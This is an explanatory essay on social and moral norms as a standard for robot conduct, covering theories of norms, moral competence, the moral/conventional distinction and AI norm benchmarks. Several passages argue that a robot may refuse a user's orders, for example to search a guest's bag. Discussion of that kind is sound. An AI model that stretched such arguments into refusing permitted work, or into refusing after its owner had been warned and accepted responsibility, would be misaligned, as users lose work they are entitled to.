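# Social and Moral Norms as the Standard for Judging Robot Conduct

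## Norms, commands and the robot's problem

Social and moral norms are the rules that members of a group use to guide their own conduct and judge one another's. They cover small matters, such as how loudly to talk in a library, and grave ones, such as when one person may hurt another. People also apply these rules to robots that work among them in homes, hospitals and schools. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and human-robot interaction therefore ask which norms a robot should follow, how it could identify them, and what it should do when a person orders it to break one.

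Suppose an elderly man lives at home with a care robot that fetches things, reminds him to take his medicine and responds to spoken requests. A visitor comes for tea, leaves her bag on a chair in the hall and steps out into the garden. The man tells the robot to look inside the bag and report what is there. He gives no reason, and the visitor has not said that anyone may open it.

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who study how robots should handle spoken orders, proposed a sequence of tests for a robot to run before it accepts a task. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) summarises the tests as five questions. Does the robot know how to do the task? Is it physically able to do it? Can it do it right now? Does its social role oblige it to do it? Would doing it violate a normative principle?

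The care robot knows how to open a bag, is physically able to do it and has nothing more urgent to do. Its role also favours obeying, since it is there to help this man. That leaves the question about principles, which has several parts. Is there a rule, in this household or in the society around it, against looking into a guest's bag? Does the rule bind a machine in the way it would bind a nephew? Does anything lift the rule, such as the visitor having asked for her glasses? How bad would the breach be, and does the man's wish outweigh it? If it does not, the robot still needs something to do instead and something to say to him.

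Researchers have studied similar cases. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a care-home resident, Mohammed, who asks a robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. Much of the difficulty is guessing what he wants, since the bag might just as well hold his phone. The visitor's bag is closer to an experiment in *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019), because in both cases the person with the most to lose is out of the room. Participants in the experiment watched a video of a student asking a robot to check an absent classmate's wallet for money.

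### What a norm is

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others do too. Other definitions exist, but this one is enough to start with. In the paper's example, many people put milk in their coffee but do not demand that others do, so this is a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of one another.

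The same test separates norms from shared habits. A family may eat at seven every evening and not blame a member who eats at eight. Norms also differ from values such as honesty and loyalty, which *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) treats as ideals that many different actions can serve. Privacy is a value in this sense, and "do not open a guest's bag" is a norm that serves it in one kind of situation. A robot given only the value would still have to work out what privacy requires in the hall.

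Laws and norms overlap but are not the same. A state enacts and enforces its laws, whereas norms are informal. Some norms do appear in law, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), a norm can influence behaviour without being written down. For example, no statute sets how close to stand to someone in conversation. A law can also apply where nobody present cares about it. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss the example of a robot taxi whose passenger orders an illegal U-turn on an empty street, arguing that there are no cameras or police. The taxi refuses because the turn is illegal whether or not anyone is watching.

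Norms come in three kinds. A prescription requires an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission allows one without requiring it. A prescription requires the man's robot to help him, and a prohibition very probably forbids it to go through a guest's things. If the visitor had told it to take the biscuits out of her bag, it would have had permission to make the same arm movement.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues point out that a prescription guides an agent directly towards an action, while a prohibition only removes an option. A robot that identifies the prohibition on opening the bag still does not know whether to ask the man why he wants to know, call the visitor in from the garden, or decline. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest that in a robot's planning software, prescriptions should generate goals, permissions should confirm goals the robot already has, and prohibitions should stop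 the robot from pursuing a goal when a step towards it is prohibited. They also warn that checking every possible action against every norm could quickly overwhelm the computer, so the robot needs a way to narrow down which norms are relevant.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues write the whole structure compactly:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D(f), P⟩

Here S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the type of norm (prescription, prohibition or permission), and f is how strongly members demand compliance. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community actually complies. In the bag example, C is a social visit at home, A is opening the guest's bag, D is a prohibition, and P is the share of people who leave guests' bags alone. Some researchers combine D and f into a single scale, from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions.

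### What people do, what they approve of and what is right

Three questions about the bag are easily confused: what people do, what they think one ought to do, and what is right. Psychologists call a pattern in what people do a descriptive norm and a pattern in what they approve of an injunctive norm. FORRT's *Social Norms*, an open textbook chapter, traces this distinction to Robert Cialdini and colleagues in 1990.

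What people do usually matches what they approve of, but not always. Malle, Bello and Scheutz observe that people sometimes still strongly demand that a norm be followed when compliance is already declining, and that they may widely follow a norm nobody demands very strongly if following it benefits them. Suppose that everyone in the man's family goes through everyone else's bags. A robot that learned only by watching would conclude that this is allowed. But if asked, the same relatives might well condemn the practice, at least in others.

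Neither discovery settles whether the man is entitled to know what his visitor carries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a community's prevailing norms can be more or less fair, and that people can criticise and change them. A household that expected its servants to spy on guests would have had a norm that its members had good reason to drop. Observation can reveal what people do and surveys can reveal what they approve of, but concluding what is right requires a further premise, for instance that being right simply consists in having a community's approval. That premise is contested in moral philosophy.

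A few more terms recur in research on how people judge a breach. Wrongness is a judgement of an act, while blame is a judgement of an agent for an act and also depends on the agent's intentions and reasons. Severity is how serious people judge a particular violation to be. Norm strength is how strongly a community demands that its members follow a norm (the force f above). English has phrases for different degrees of norm strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Violations of the same norm can differ in severity. For example, glancing into a guest's open bag and reading the letters inside it both break the rule about guests' bags, but the second is worse.

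*When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) illustrates the difference between wrongness and blame with an example. Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a store without paying, and about 75% of people judge that she did it intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, they no longer doubt that it was intentional, but they can see her reason for stealing. If they learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, the act looks like an accident. The store is missing a shirt either way, but the blame Sharon deserves changes. Similarly, if a robot opened the visitor's bag believing it was the man's own, people would have grounds to blame it less than a robot that did the same thing knowing whose bag it was. Some of the blame might go to the man who gave the order.

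### Why people hold robots to norms

Slavkovik and colleagues accept that machines exist to carry out what people want, but they reject unconditional obedience because a machine that always does as it is told is possibly unsafe and not even useful. They give the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when the light is green, just as a driver runs a red light.

Part of the case for norms comes from where robots work. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, explains that norms guide people's actions, make others predictable and settle who does which job. A visitor can leave her bag in the hall because she trusts that nobody will open it. If a robot might open it, she loses that assurance, even if the robot never steals anything. In an interview for Brown Alumni Magazine's *Right from Wrong* (2014),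 Malle asked people unnerved by moral robots to picture the alternative, a robot that cares for an ailing mother but has no idea of basic politeness.

Robots that understand speech add to the problem because almost anyone can direct them without training. Jackson and colleagues expect people to give them improper commands out of ignorance, malice or curiosity. Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (2016) gives mundane examples, including a preschooler who orders a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window and a forgetful owner who wants clothes washed again when they have just come out of the washer. In *Why and how robots should say 'no'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) consider it inevitable that such robots will receive some commands that might violate normative principles.

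People also tend to hold robots responsible for what they do. Malle and Scheutz cite studies in which participants readily blamed a robot for breaking a norm, in imagined scenarios and in face-to-face encounters. They add that blame could regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot could take the criticism into account when making its next choice. It is a separate empirical question how closely the norms people apply to robots match those they apply to each other.

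Slavkovik and colleagues take a competing view of who should answer for a breach. They reason that if machines are first and foremost tools that extend a person's will, that person should be able to require a machine to violate a norm, as long as he or she understands the violation and accepts liability for it. On this view, the man could insist on the search once he had been warned. Yet they would not let a user override a refusal that protects bystanders from physical danger, because bystanders cannot consent to the risk in the way an operator can. The visitor has not consented to the search either, and it is not obvious why her privacy should be easier to override than her safety.

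### Moral competence as a set of abilities

To handle the bag well, a robot would need moral competence, which Malle and Scheutz divide into five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect (detecting and evaluating violations), moral decision making and action, and moral communication. They treat the system of norms as necessary for the other four, since norms are the standards by which anyone evaluates a decision or behaviour. Their later chapter in *Learning How to Behave* regroups the elements into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities that draw on them (judgement, action and communication).

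Malle and Scheutz deliberately require less for moral competence than many philosophers would. They distinguish it from moral agency, which writers have tied to consciousness, free will or a soul. They also allow it to be partial, so a robot might recognise that opening the bag would be wrong but be unable to explain this to the man. They list the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another and, they think, will expect of social robots to some degree, but they don't claim to have found what "true" moral competence is. They also predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if they perceive it to have a norm system and at least one of the other elements. They infer this from research that mostly concerns how humans judge humans, and the paper contains no experiment that tests the prediction.

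Malle and Scheutz describe a norm system in which particular contexts activate particular norms, people keep updating the norms, and the norms form flexible hierarchies. For example, a concrete rule (leave the bag shut) serves a broader principle (respect guests' belongings), which serves a value (privacy). In 2015 they judged that all of this was within reach of the AI of the day, especially in a restricted setting such as elderly home care. They also cautioned that an agent can detect violations and still fail to use norms in its own planning, as young children often do.

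Recent tests of AI models support that caution. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that work from images and text (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) on 550 simulated everyday scenes. In each scene, the model could reach an ordinary goal with or without breaking a norm that the instructions did not mention. The tasks included waiting in a queue, staying out of private rooms and respecting other people's belongings. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of cases but complied with the norm in only 24.7%. Compliance rose when the researchers named a broad category of norm, and rose further when they stated the specific rule. The models could therefore often follow a norm, but they frequently did not notice that one applied.

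*NormGym* (2026) also suggests that most of the difficulty lies in finding out what the norm is. It places a model among agents whose norms the model must infer while completing a task. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the true norm, it both completed the task and followed the norm 90.7% of the time.

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark that most closely matches the man's household. Models control a simulated home robot over a week of family life. Frontier models tended to do worse when they had to reconcile competing interests or fulfil a request within safety constraints and household rules. In one episode, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for it. To pass, the robot has to move the cup, because refusing alone would leave it within her reach.

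## What makes a rule a norm of a group

To infer that a household has a norm against opening guests' bags, a robot needs a criterion for what makes a rule a norm of that household. Philosophers and social scientists have proposed criteria based on what people do, what they approve of, what they believe about one another, or some mixture of these. A robot that uses the wrong criterion will infer norms that people do not have and miss some that they do.

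### Norms as solutions to shared problems

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis explained conventions, such as driving on the right, with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices, one for each person, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. When everyone drives on the right, a driver who moves to the left gains nothing and may crash. Driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it. Cristina Bicchieri's *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) describes a convention in Lewis's sense as one of several equilibria of a coordination game, a situation in which people mainly want to match one another.

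Someone could test whether a rule is a norm of a group by asking whether nearly everyone follows it, whether each person does best by following it as long as the others do, and whether a different rule would have served the same purpose.

In 1977, Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about situations in which people's interests conflict, with the prisoner's dilemma as her main example. Suppose two flatmates both want a clean kitchen, but each would rather leave the cleaning to the other. If both do, the kitchen stays dirty and both are worse off than if both had cleaned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2023), Ullmann-Margalit held that problems of this type generate the norms that solve them, and that sanctions back up those norms. By her test, therefore, a rule is a norm of a group if the group's members face such a problem and the rule, with its penalties,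 solves it.

Some norms solve no problem. Bicchieri discusses honour killing, in which a family murders a female relative whose conduct has supposedly shamed it. She argues that the practice did not arise from a shared dilemma and that everyone would benefit from some other arrangement. It persists because a family that refuses on its own faces ridicule and ostracism. So a robot could not identify a community's norms by working out which rules would be good for the community.

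### Bicchieri's account: preferences that depend on expectations

Bicchieri defines a social norm by the reasons people have for following it. John Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, quotes her 2017 definition, on which a rule is a social norm if people prefer to conform to it on condition that they believe two things:

- most people in their reference network conform to it (an empirical expectation), and
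- most people in their reference network believe they ought to conform to it (a normative expectation).

A reference network is the set of people whose conduct and opinions matter to someone when they make a particular choice. It may be much smaller than society, or its members may be far away. Bicchieri's earlier chapter, *The Rules We Live By* (2006), lists a further condition called contingency, which requires that people be aware of the rule and the type of situation it applies to. She sets no fixed percentage for how many people must conform. Individuals have their own thresholds, and a person need only believe that theirs has been reached.

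The definition does not include the person's own opinion of the rule. A normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs, and Bicchieri predicts that people will usually follow it when it conflicts with what they personally think is right. A convention needs only the empirical expectation. To use a signalling code, I have to believe that others use it, but nobody has to think that I ought to.

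### How a norm changes the game

Bicchieri also claims that a norm of cooperation turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. She ranks the outcomes without giving numbers, but points make the mechanism easier to follow. In each cell, the first number is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

**Without a norm**

| | Ben cleans | Ben shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cleans** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
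| **Ann shirks** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Ben cleans, Ann gets 8 by shirking and 6 by cleaning. If he shirks, she gets 4 by shirking and 2 by cleaning. She therefore does better by shirking whatever he does, and the same is true of him. The only equilibrium is for both to shirk and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if both cleaned.

Now suppose the flatmates have a norm of cleaning up, and anyone who shirks while the other cleans loses 5 points through reproach, guilt or lost goodwill. This lowers the shirker's score from 8 to 3.

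**With a norm**

| | Ben cleans | Ben shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cleans** | 6, 6 | 2, 3 |
| **Ann shirks** | 3, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Ann expects Ben to clean, she now does better by cleaning too (6 against 3). If she expects him to shirk, she still does better by shirking (4 against 2). The game has two equilibria, one in which both follow the norm and one in which neither does. The order of the outcomes matches Bicchieri's. For each flatmate, both cleaning is best, both shirking is second, shirking alone is third and cleaning alone is worst.

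Whether Ann should clean depends on how likely she thinks Ben is to clean. Call that probability *q*. Cleaning is worth 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) to her on average, or 2 + 4*q*. Shirking is worth 3*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − *q*. Cleaning is therefore better when *q* is above 0.4. More generally, if a lone shirker loses *d* points under the norm, Ann should clean when *q* is greater than 2/*d*. A penalty of 2 points or less never makes cleaning the better choice, while a penalty of 10 does if she thinks the chance that Ben will clean is more than one in five. The probability *q* is Ann's empirical expectation, and *d* depends largely on her normative expectation, since she would feel little guilt and fear little reproach if she thought nobody minded.

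Breaking this norm leaves Ben with 2 points for cleaning alone instead of 6. Bicchieri contrasts this with greeting conventions. Someone who bows where everyone else shakes hands may look odd, but the others lose hardly anything, so they have little reason to punish the mistake.

Payoffs do not always distinguish the two. Bicchieri imagines a pair who settle on a signalling code and then agree to fine each other for breaking it. An observer could not tell from the payoffs whether they follow the code to communicate or to avoid the fine. She therefore defines norms by people's expectations and reasons instead of by the structure of the game.

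Ken Binmore's *Social norms or social preferences?* (2010) proposes treating norms as devices for selecting an equilibrium, and criticises economists who explain norms by adding concern for others' welfare to people's preferences. Because Ann and Ben will face the same sink tomorrow, they can cooperate in ways that a single encounter would not allow. A norm could then determine which of several workable patterns they follow, without changing the payoffs on any given day. Either explanation could account for the clean kitchen the robot sees.

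### Attitudes and demands

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood do not require people to follow a norm at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports their definition, a principle is a norm in a group if and only if:

- a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to it, and
- a significant proportion of the members know that a significant proportion have such attitudes.

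A normative attitude here is a person's own judgement, emotion or expectation in support of the principle, such as thinking that people should clean up after themselves. The second condition excludes a group whose members all approve of something without knowing that the others do. Brennan and colleagues think that the distinctive function of norms is to make people accountable to one another, and that this separates a norm from a practice that people merely share.

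According to Malle, Bello and Scheutz, an instruction is a norm of a group only if enough people in the group both follow it and demand that others follow it. They distinguish the existence of a norm from an individual's compliance with it. An agent complies only if it knows that both conditions hold and tries to follow the instruction because they hold. A robot that leaves a visitor's bag shut only because its gripper cannot work the clasp is therefore not complying with a norm.

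### Four test cases

The definitions agree on ordinary examples such as queuing. They disagree about less ordinary ones, and four cases bring this out.

The first case is brushing one's teeth in the morning. The second is a rule in an office kitchen that people must wash their own cups. Most do not, but most still complain about those who do not. In the third, everyone at a firm stays until seven because each thinks the others expect it, although nobody privately believes anyone should. The fourth is a rule in a village below a dam. The villagers agree that drivers must take neighbours who have no car if the dam gives way, which has not happened yet.

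| Is it a norm? | Lewis and Ullmann-Margalit | Bicchieri | Brennan and colleagues | Malle, Bello and Scheutz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth brushing | No | No | Only if people hold one another to it | Only if people demand it |
| Washing cups | No | Not once people know how many ignore it | Yes | Not if too few follow it |
| Staying until seven | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if people demand it in public |
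| Rescue by car | Unclear | Yes, if people expect it of one another | Yes | Not yet |

Bicchieri uses tooth brushing to show that a widespread habit is not enough to make a norm. She brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, so her preference is not conditional. For the same reason, brushing is not one of several equilibria that people could have coordinated on. The other two definitions leave room for doubt, because many people would agree that one ought to brush. Bicchieri notes that her friends might think she ought to diet for her health, but they would say so out of concern and would not consider punishing her. If "you ought to brush" is advice of this kind, nobody is holding anyone to account. But parents do demand that their children brush, so there may be a norm for children and only a habit among adults.

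Brennan and colleagues would call the rule about washing cups a norm because people believe in it and know that others do. On Bicchieri's account, the full sink removes the empirical expectation that others will wash up, and with it most people's reason to do so. She considers "nobody else pays" a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues when only a social norm is at stake. If people broke the rule secretly, the expectation and the norm could both survive. Under the definition from Malle, Bello and Scheutz, a rule that too few people follow is not a norm, even if people strongly demand compliance. The relatives who go through one another's bags but condemn the practice when asked are in the same position as the office workers.

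A rule can be a norm of a group even if its members avoid situations where they would have to follow it. *The Rules We Live By* describes Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and returning favours. They hunted alone to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share with, and mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and be owed something in return. An observer would have seen almost no sharing, so a robot that only counted acts of compliance would have missed the norm, even though it explains why the Ik went to so much trouble.

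Pluralistic ignorance is psychologists' term for a state in which people all behave alike but each believes that their own attitudes differ from everyone else's. Bicchieri explains that it develops because people look to one another for clues about what is appropriate, but see only behaviour, not opinions. They keep their objections to themselves for fear of ridicule or exclusion. Each person knows that they are conforming under pressure, but assumes that the others conform because they approve. They all infer that they are alone in disliking the rule, and by continuing to follow it they give one another further evidence that everyone else approves.

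Robyn Dawes reported a case of such misjudgement in 1972. All the landlords whom researchers interviewed would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

Brennan and colleagues deny that a rule can be a norm if almost nobody endorses it. They criticise Bicchieri's theory for allowing norms to rest on unfounded expectations, which Lawless considers a strength. Bicchieri has the better case for predicting behaviour, because as far as anyone in the office can tell, an employee who leaves at five would still be taking a risk. Announcing how few people endorse the rule might not change that. Bicchieri points out that people must also believe the figures and trust that others will change their behaviour, which is why public pledges sometimes succeed.

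No villager has yet had a chance to follow the rule about rescue by car, so it does not meet Malle, Bello and Scheutz's condition, as worded, that people "indeed follow" the instruction. The condition could be widened to include people who would follow the instruction if the occasion arose, and a robot working in a new setting would probably need this wider reading. Bicchieri's definition applies more easily, since the villagers can have beliefs about what their neighbours will do in a flood. It is unclear whether the rule is a norm under game theory, because rescue may be an equilibrium of the situation the villagers expect, but they have not yet been in that situation.

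### Objections to building norms from attitudes

Daniel Hausman's *Fairness and Social Norms* (2008) praises Bicchieri's theory of norms but criticises how she builds their influence into preferences. Hausman also argues that her theory cannot explain results from the ultimatum game unless she adds a theory of fairness. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything.

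An experiment that Bicchieri and Alex Chavez ran in 2010 offers a partial answer. Proposers could split $10 equally, keep $8 and give $2, or let a coin decide between those two divisions. Most participants believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when everyone knew about it and could see whether they had used it. When responders knew about the coin but could not tell whether the proposer had used it, the most common choice was to keep $8. So even when people agree about what is fair, whether they act on it depends partly on what others expect and can see, much as Bicchieri's theory predicts. But the experiment does not explain why people regard an equal split and a coin toss as fair, so it does not provide the theory of fairness that Hausman requested.

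Lawless's more basic complaint is that Bicchieri starts with individuals and their attitudes when she should start with the social arrangements they live in. One of her examples is a new mother in Sierra Leone who has learned that colostrum, the first milk, is good for her baby but does not give it because her mother-in-law disapproves. Lawless asks why a mother-in-law's opinion matters so much. Presumably there are norms about who counts as a mother-in-law and which matters she has authority over. If those norms also consist in deference to some reference network, such as the village elders, then the elders' authority needs explaining too, and so on without end.

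Lawless considers two ways to stop the regress. The first is that people simply care about the opinions of whoever is around them. He answers that norms still help determine whose opinions count, as sexism and racism show. The second is that some people can simply force others to comply. He replies that lasting power to coerce usually depends on norms that authorise some people to use force or to call on others to use it.

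The regress is a serious problem for explaining every social norm in terms of individual attitudes, but less so for finding out whether a particular norm exists. A robot can establish that the man's relatives defer to his sister about how to treat guests without explaining where her authority came from.

Lawless's other objection matters more for a robot. Many norms give people the power to do something, without requiring or forbidding anything. His example is saving someone a place in a queue, which is possible only because norms make an action count as saving a place. The visitor has a similar power to let someone into her bag. When she says "go ahead", she changes what others may do, but the man cannot do this by saying the same words about her bag.

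One reply translates such powers into ordinary requirements, such as "if A commands S to do something, S must do it". Lawless argues that this translation presupposes what it should explain. The same words can be a command from one person and a joke or advice from another, and there is no complete list of ways to give a command. People must know who has authority before they can tell whether someone has exercised it. This seems right about how people understand one another, and it means a robot with a list of rules would also need to know who can invoke or waive them.

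He himself proposes that social norms belong to shared practices of representing things in words and actions. A relative who scolds the man for opening the bag represents the act as wrong and herself as entitled to object. If he apologises and others back her up, they cooperate with both representations. The norm is better established the more fully and exclusively people cooperate in this way, whatever they privately think. On this view, staying until seven can also be a norm.

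Daniel Kelly and Taylor Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, object that Bicchieri's conditions cover only some norms. They argue that humans have evolved psychological mechanisms for noticing, learning and enforcing the rules of their group. By age three, children attend to signs that a behaviour is normative and infer the rule behind it. Once people have fully acquired a norm, they want to follow it for its own sake and feel an impulse to punish those who break it. The norm is social because they learned it from others, not because they follow it in response to what others expect.

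These accounts differ on what happens when expectations collapse. Suppose someone who usually tells the truth moves to a place where everybody lies. If she was honest because she was following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, she no longer has a reason to keep it up. Kelly and Davis would expect her to still feel some pull towards honesty, although other motives might override it. Bicchieri could reply that a rule someone follows unconditionally is a moral norm, but Kelly and Davis think people also follow norms of etiquette, language and religion for their own sake.

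There is evidence on both sides. People often obey norms when nobody could catch them, which fits Kelly and Davis's view. But studies have repeatedly found that people's personal beliefs about what is right predict their behavior poorly, and that their beliefs about the group's opinion predict it better. Bicchieri agrees that people usually follow norms without deliberating, and thinks they may become aware of the expectations behind a norm only when someone violates them. Kelly and Davis regard the two approaches as largely compatible, and a community may well contain people of both kinds following the same rule.

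### Whether a norm needs sanctions

Some definitions of a norm require punishment. The political scientist Robert Axelrod wrote in 1986 that a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them if they do not. Kelly and Davis likewise hold that "oughts" imply punishment and reward. Malle, Bello and Scheutz disagree, because they can imagine a community that has never needed sanctions to uphold a rule, and they see no reason to call the rule less of a norm.

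Bicchieri's position is less settled. In 2006 she wrote that social norms "may not be enforced at all". By 2014 her definition of normative expectations included the possibility of sanctions, and she cited sanctions to explain why defecting is less rewarding once a norm exists. However, she counts guilt as an internal sanction and allows that people sometimes conform just because they think others have a right to expect it. In the kitchen example, Ann could lose all 5 points through guilt, even if Ben said nothing.

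The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out several problems with defining norms by external punishment. Punishing people usually burdens the punisher, so punishers need a motive. Axelrod suggested a further norm requiring people to punish offenders, but then someone has to enforce that norm too. Fear of punishment also fails to distinguish social norms from other rules. A sunbather who keeps her swimsuit on only to avoid a fine would do so whatever other people did or thought.

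Separating actual punishment from readiness to punish resolves part of the disagreement. Kelly and Davis claim only that people feel an impulse to punish, which they may suppress. This is close to the demand that Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe. The villagers below the dam have never punished anyone for leaving a neighbour behind, but they would surely be furious with a driver who did. The absence of punishment may therefore only mean that everybody complies. Punishment, when it occurs, is good evidence of a norm but not conclusive, because a bully can punish people for breaking a rule that nobody else supports.

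### What a robot would have to look for

A robot built on the ideas of Lewis and Ullmann-Margalit would look for a settled pattern of behaviour and the problem that pattern solves. It might notice that guests leave their bags unattended and that their hosts do not open them, and conclude that both sides benefit from this trust. It would have little evidence in a household that rarely has visitors, and it could overlook norms that benefit nobody.

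On Bicchieri's account, the robot would need to find out what people believe about one another. This includes what the man thinks his relatives and friends do with a guest's bag, what he thinks they would say about opening one, and whether he would act differently if either belief changed. Researchers have ways of measuring such beliefs. The robot would also need to know whose opinions he cares about, which may not include the visitor's.

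According to Brennan and colleagues' account, the robot should find out what people think about opening guests' bags and whether they know that others agree. It could ignore how often people comply, but it would have to be wary of public statements, since people may publicly defend a rule they privately reject. Under Malle, Bello and Scheutz's definition, the robot would estimate both how many people leave guests' bags alone and how strongly they demand this of one another. By Lawless's argument, it should also keep track of who has the power to give permission.

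Suppose the man tells the robot that everyone in his family looks in guests' bags. If this is true and the relatives know it, a robot that follows Bicchieri's account, or that of Malle, Bello and Scheutz, has reason to doubt that the family still has a norm against looking. A robot that follows Brennan and colleagues would need to ask whether the relatives think they should look.

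## Telling moral norms from conventions

A teacher who makes pupils raise their hands before speaking can tell them to call out instead, and a pupil who then calls out does nothing wrong. But if the teacher tells a pupil to hit another child, most people think the hitting is still wrong. Psychologists call a rule authority independent if no authority can cancel it by permitting the act.

The difference matters for a robot because an order from the person in charge usually implies permission. If the rule depends on that person's authority, the order waives it and the conflict disappears. Otherwise, the act is as wrong as it was before the order. (Whether someone may then overrule the robot's refusal is a separate matter.) A robot that treated every rule as waivable would search the visitor's bag as soon as the man asked, while one that treated no rule as waivable would not let him relax the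 rules of his own house.

Many researchers distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, a survey of the research in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich explain that "moral" here contrasts with "non-moral" (such as legal or aesthetic), not with "immoral". Calling a judgement moral in this sense classifies it without endorsing it, so a moral judgement can be mistaken.

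### Turiel's task

The psychologist Elliot Turiel devised the best-known test for telling moral norms from conventions in the 1970s. Jean Piaget and Turiel's teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, believed that young children see all rules alike, as things that adults impose and enforce. Turiel suspected that children distinguish moral rules from conventions much earlier than Piaget and Kohlberg thought. He took his criteria from philosophers who had tried to define morality, especially the ideas that moral requirements apply to everyone in similar circumstances and that no institution can cancel them.

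An experimenter begins with a short story about a transgression that a child would recognise. In some stories a child hits another without provocation, steals, or destroys someone's property. In others a child wears pyjamas to school, chews gum in class or calls the teacher by her first name. The questions that follow fall into four groups, as Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, describe them:

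1. Seriousness: is the act wrong, and if so, how bad is it?
2. Authority: would it be right if the teacher said that the school had no rule against it?
3. Generality: would it also be wrong in another place or at another time?
4. Justification: why is it wrong?

In the moral pattern of answers, people say the act is seriously wrong and would be wrong anywhere, whatever the teacher says, because it harms someone, treats them unjustly or violates their rights. In the conventional pattern, they say the act is less serious and is wrong only where a rule forbids it, and their reasons concern custom, order or the threat of punishment. Turiel and his colleagues classify answers mainly by the authority and generality questions.

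The results from the first decade overwhelmingly matched Turiel's prediction. Most children gave different answers about the two types of story by age four, and often earlier. Later studies found the same pattern across several nationalities and religions, and in autistic children. Kohlberg and Piaget were wrong to think that young children have only one idea of a rule.

The claim that all rules divide this way is much stronger. It requires that the four answers reliably go together, that harm, injustice and rights violations produce the moral pattern while other transgressions produce the conventional one, and that all this holds across cultures. Critics have disputed each of these points.

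### Harmful acts that an authority permits

Kelly and colleagues noticed that almost every harmful act in these studies came from the schoolyard, even when the participants were imprisoned psychopathic murderers. They wrote nine pairs of stories about harm in adult life. In an online survey, 1,635 adults each read one pair, so about 180 people on average judged each pair. After each story, participants said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9.

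Six of the pairs varied whether an authority had forbidden the act. In one pair, a third-grade teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in the first version, while in the second there is no such law and the principal has said she may. In another pair, a sergeant who trains elite commandos threatens and physically abuses them in mock interrogations, often leaving bruises or injuries that last a week or more. The Pentagon and his superiors have prohibited this in one version, while in the other they have not and his superiors accept it.

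| Act | Said it was OK when forbidden | Said it was OK when not forbidden | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 9% | 58% | 49 |
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% | 39 |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% | 38 |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% | 16 |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% | 14 |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% | 10 |

Kelly and colleagues concluded that a substantial number of people do not treat rules against harm as authority independent. Their figures support this and refute the claim that harm reliably produces the moral pattern. But for four of the six acts, most participants still said the act was not OK when nobody had forbidden it. Permission had a large effect on judgements of the training exercise and a small one on judgements of hair pulling.

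Two more pairs varied the time or place. Many participants accepted an officer giving a drunken sailor five lashes 300 years ago but not in 2004. Eleven percent said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% said it was OK in the American South. The researchers call this difference dramatic too, although it is four percentage points and about nine in ten participants rejected slavery in both settings. The order of the stories also affected the answers in all but three scenarios, and the researchers were not sure how to interpret this.

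### Fraser's criticism and the drunken sailor

In *The nature of moral judgements and the extent of the moral domain* (2012), the philosopher Ben Fraser defended an evolutionary theory of moral judgement against Stich's objections. He argued that the stories differed in more than date or permission. Participants might have applied the same moral principle to all the stories, that harming someone is permissible when it is necessary for a sufficiently valuable end. Three centuries ago, whipping may have been the only punishment harsh enough to keep a lookout sober, and the whole crew's lives could depend on him. People may also assume that military authorities know which kinds of training are necessary. The Pentagon's approval would then be evidence that the abuse serves a purpose, much as a prescription is evidence that a patient needs a drug.

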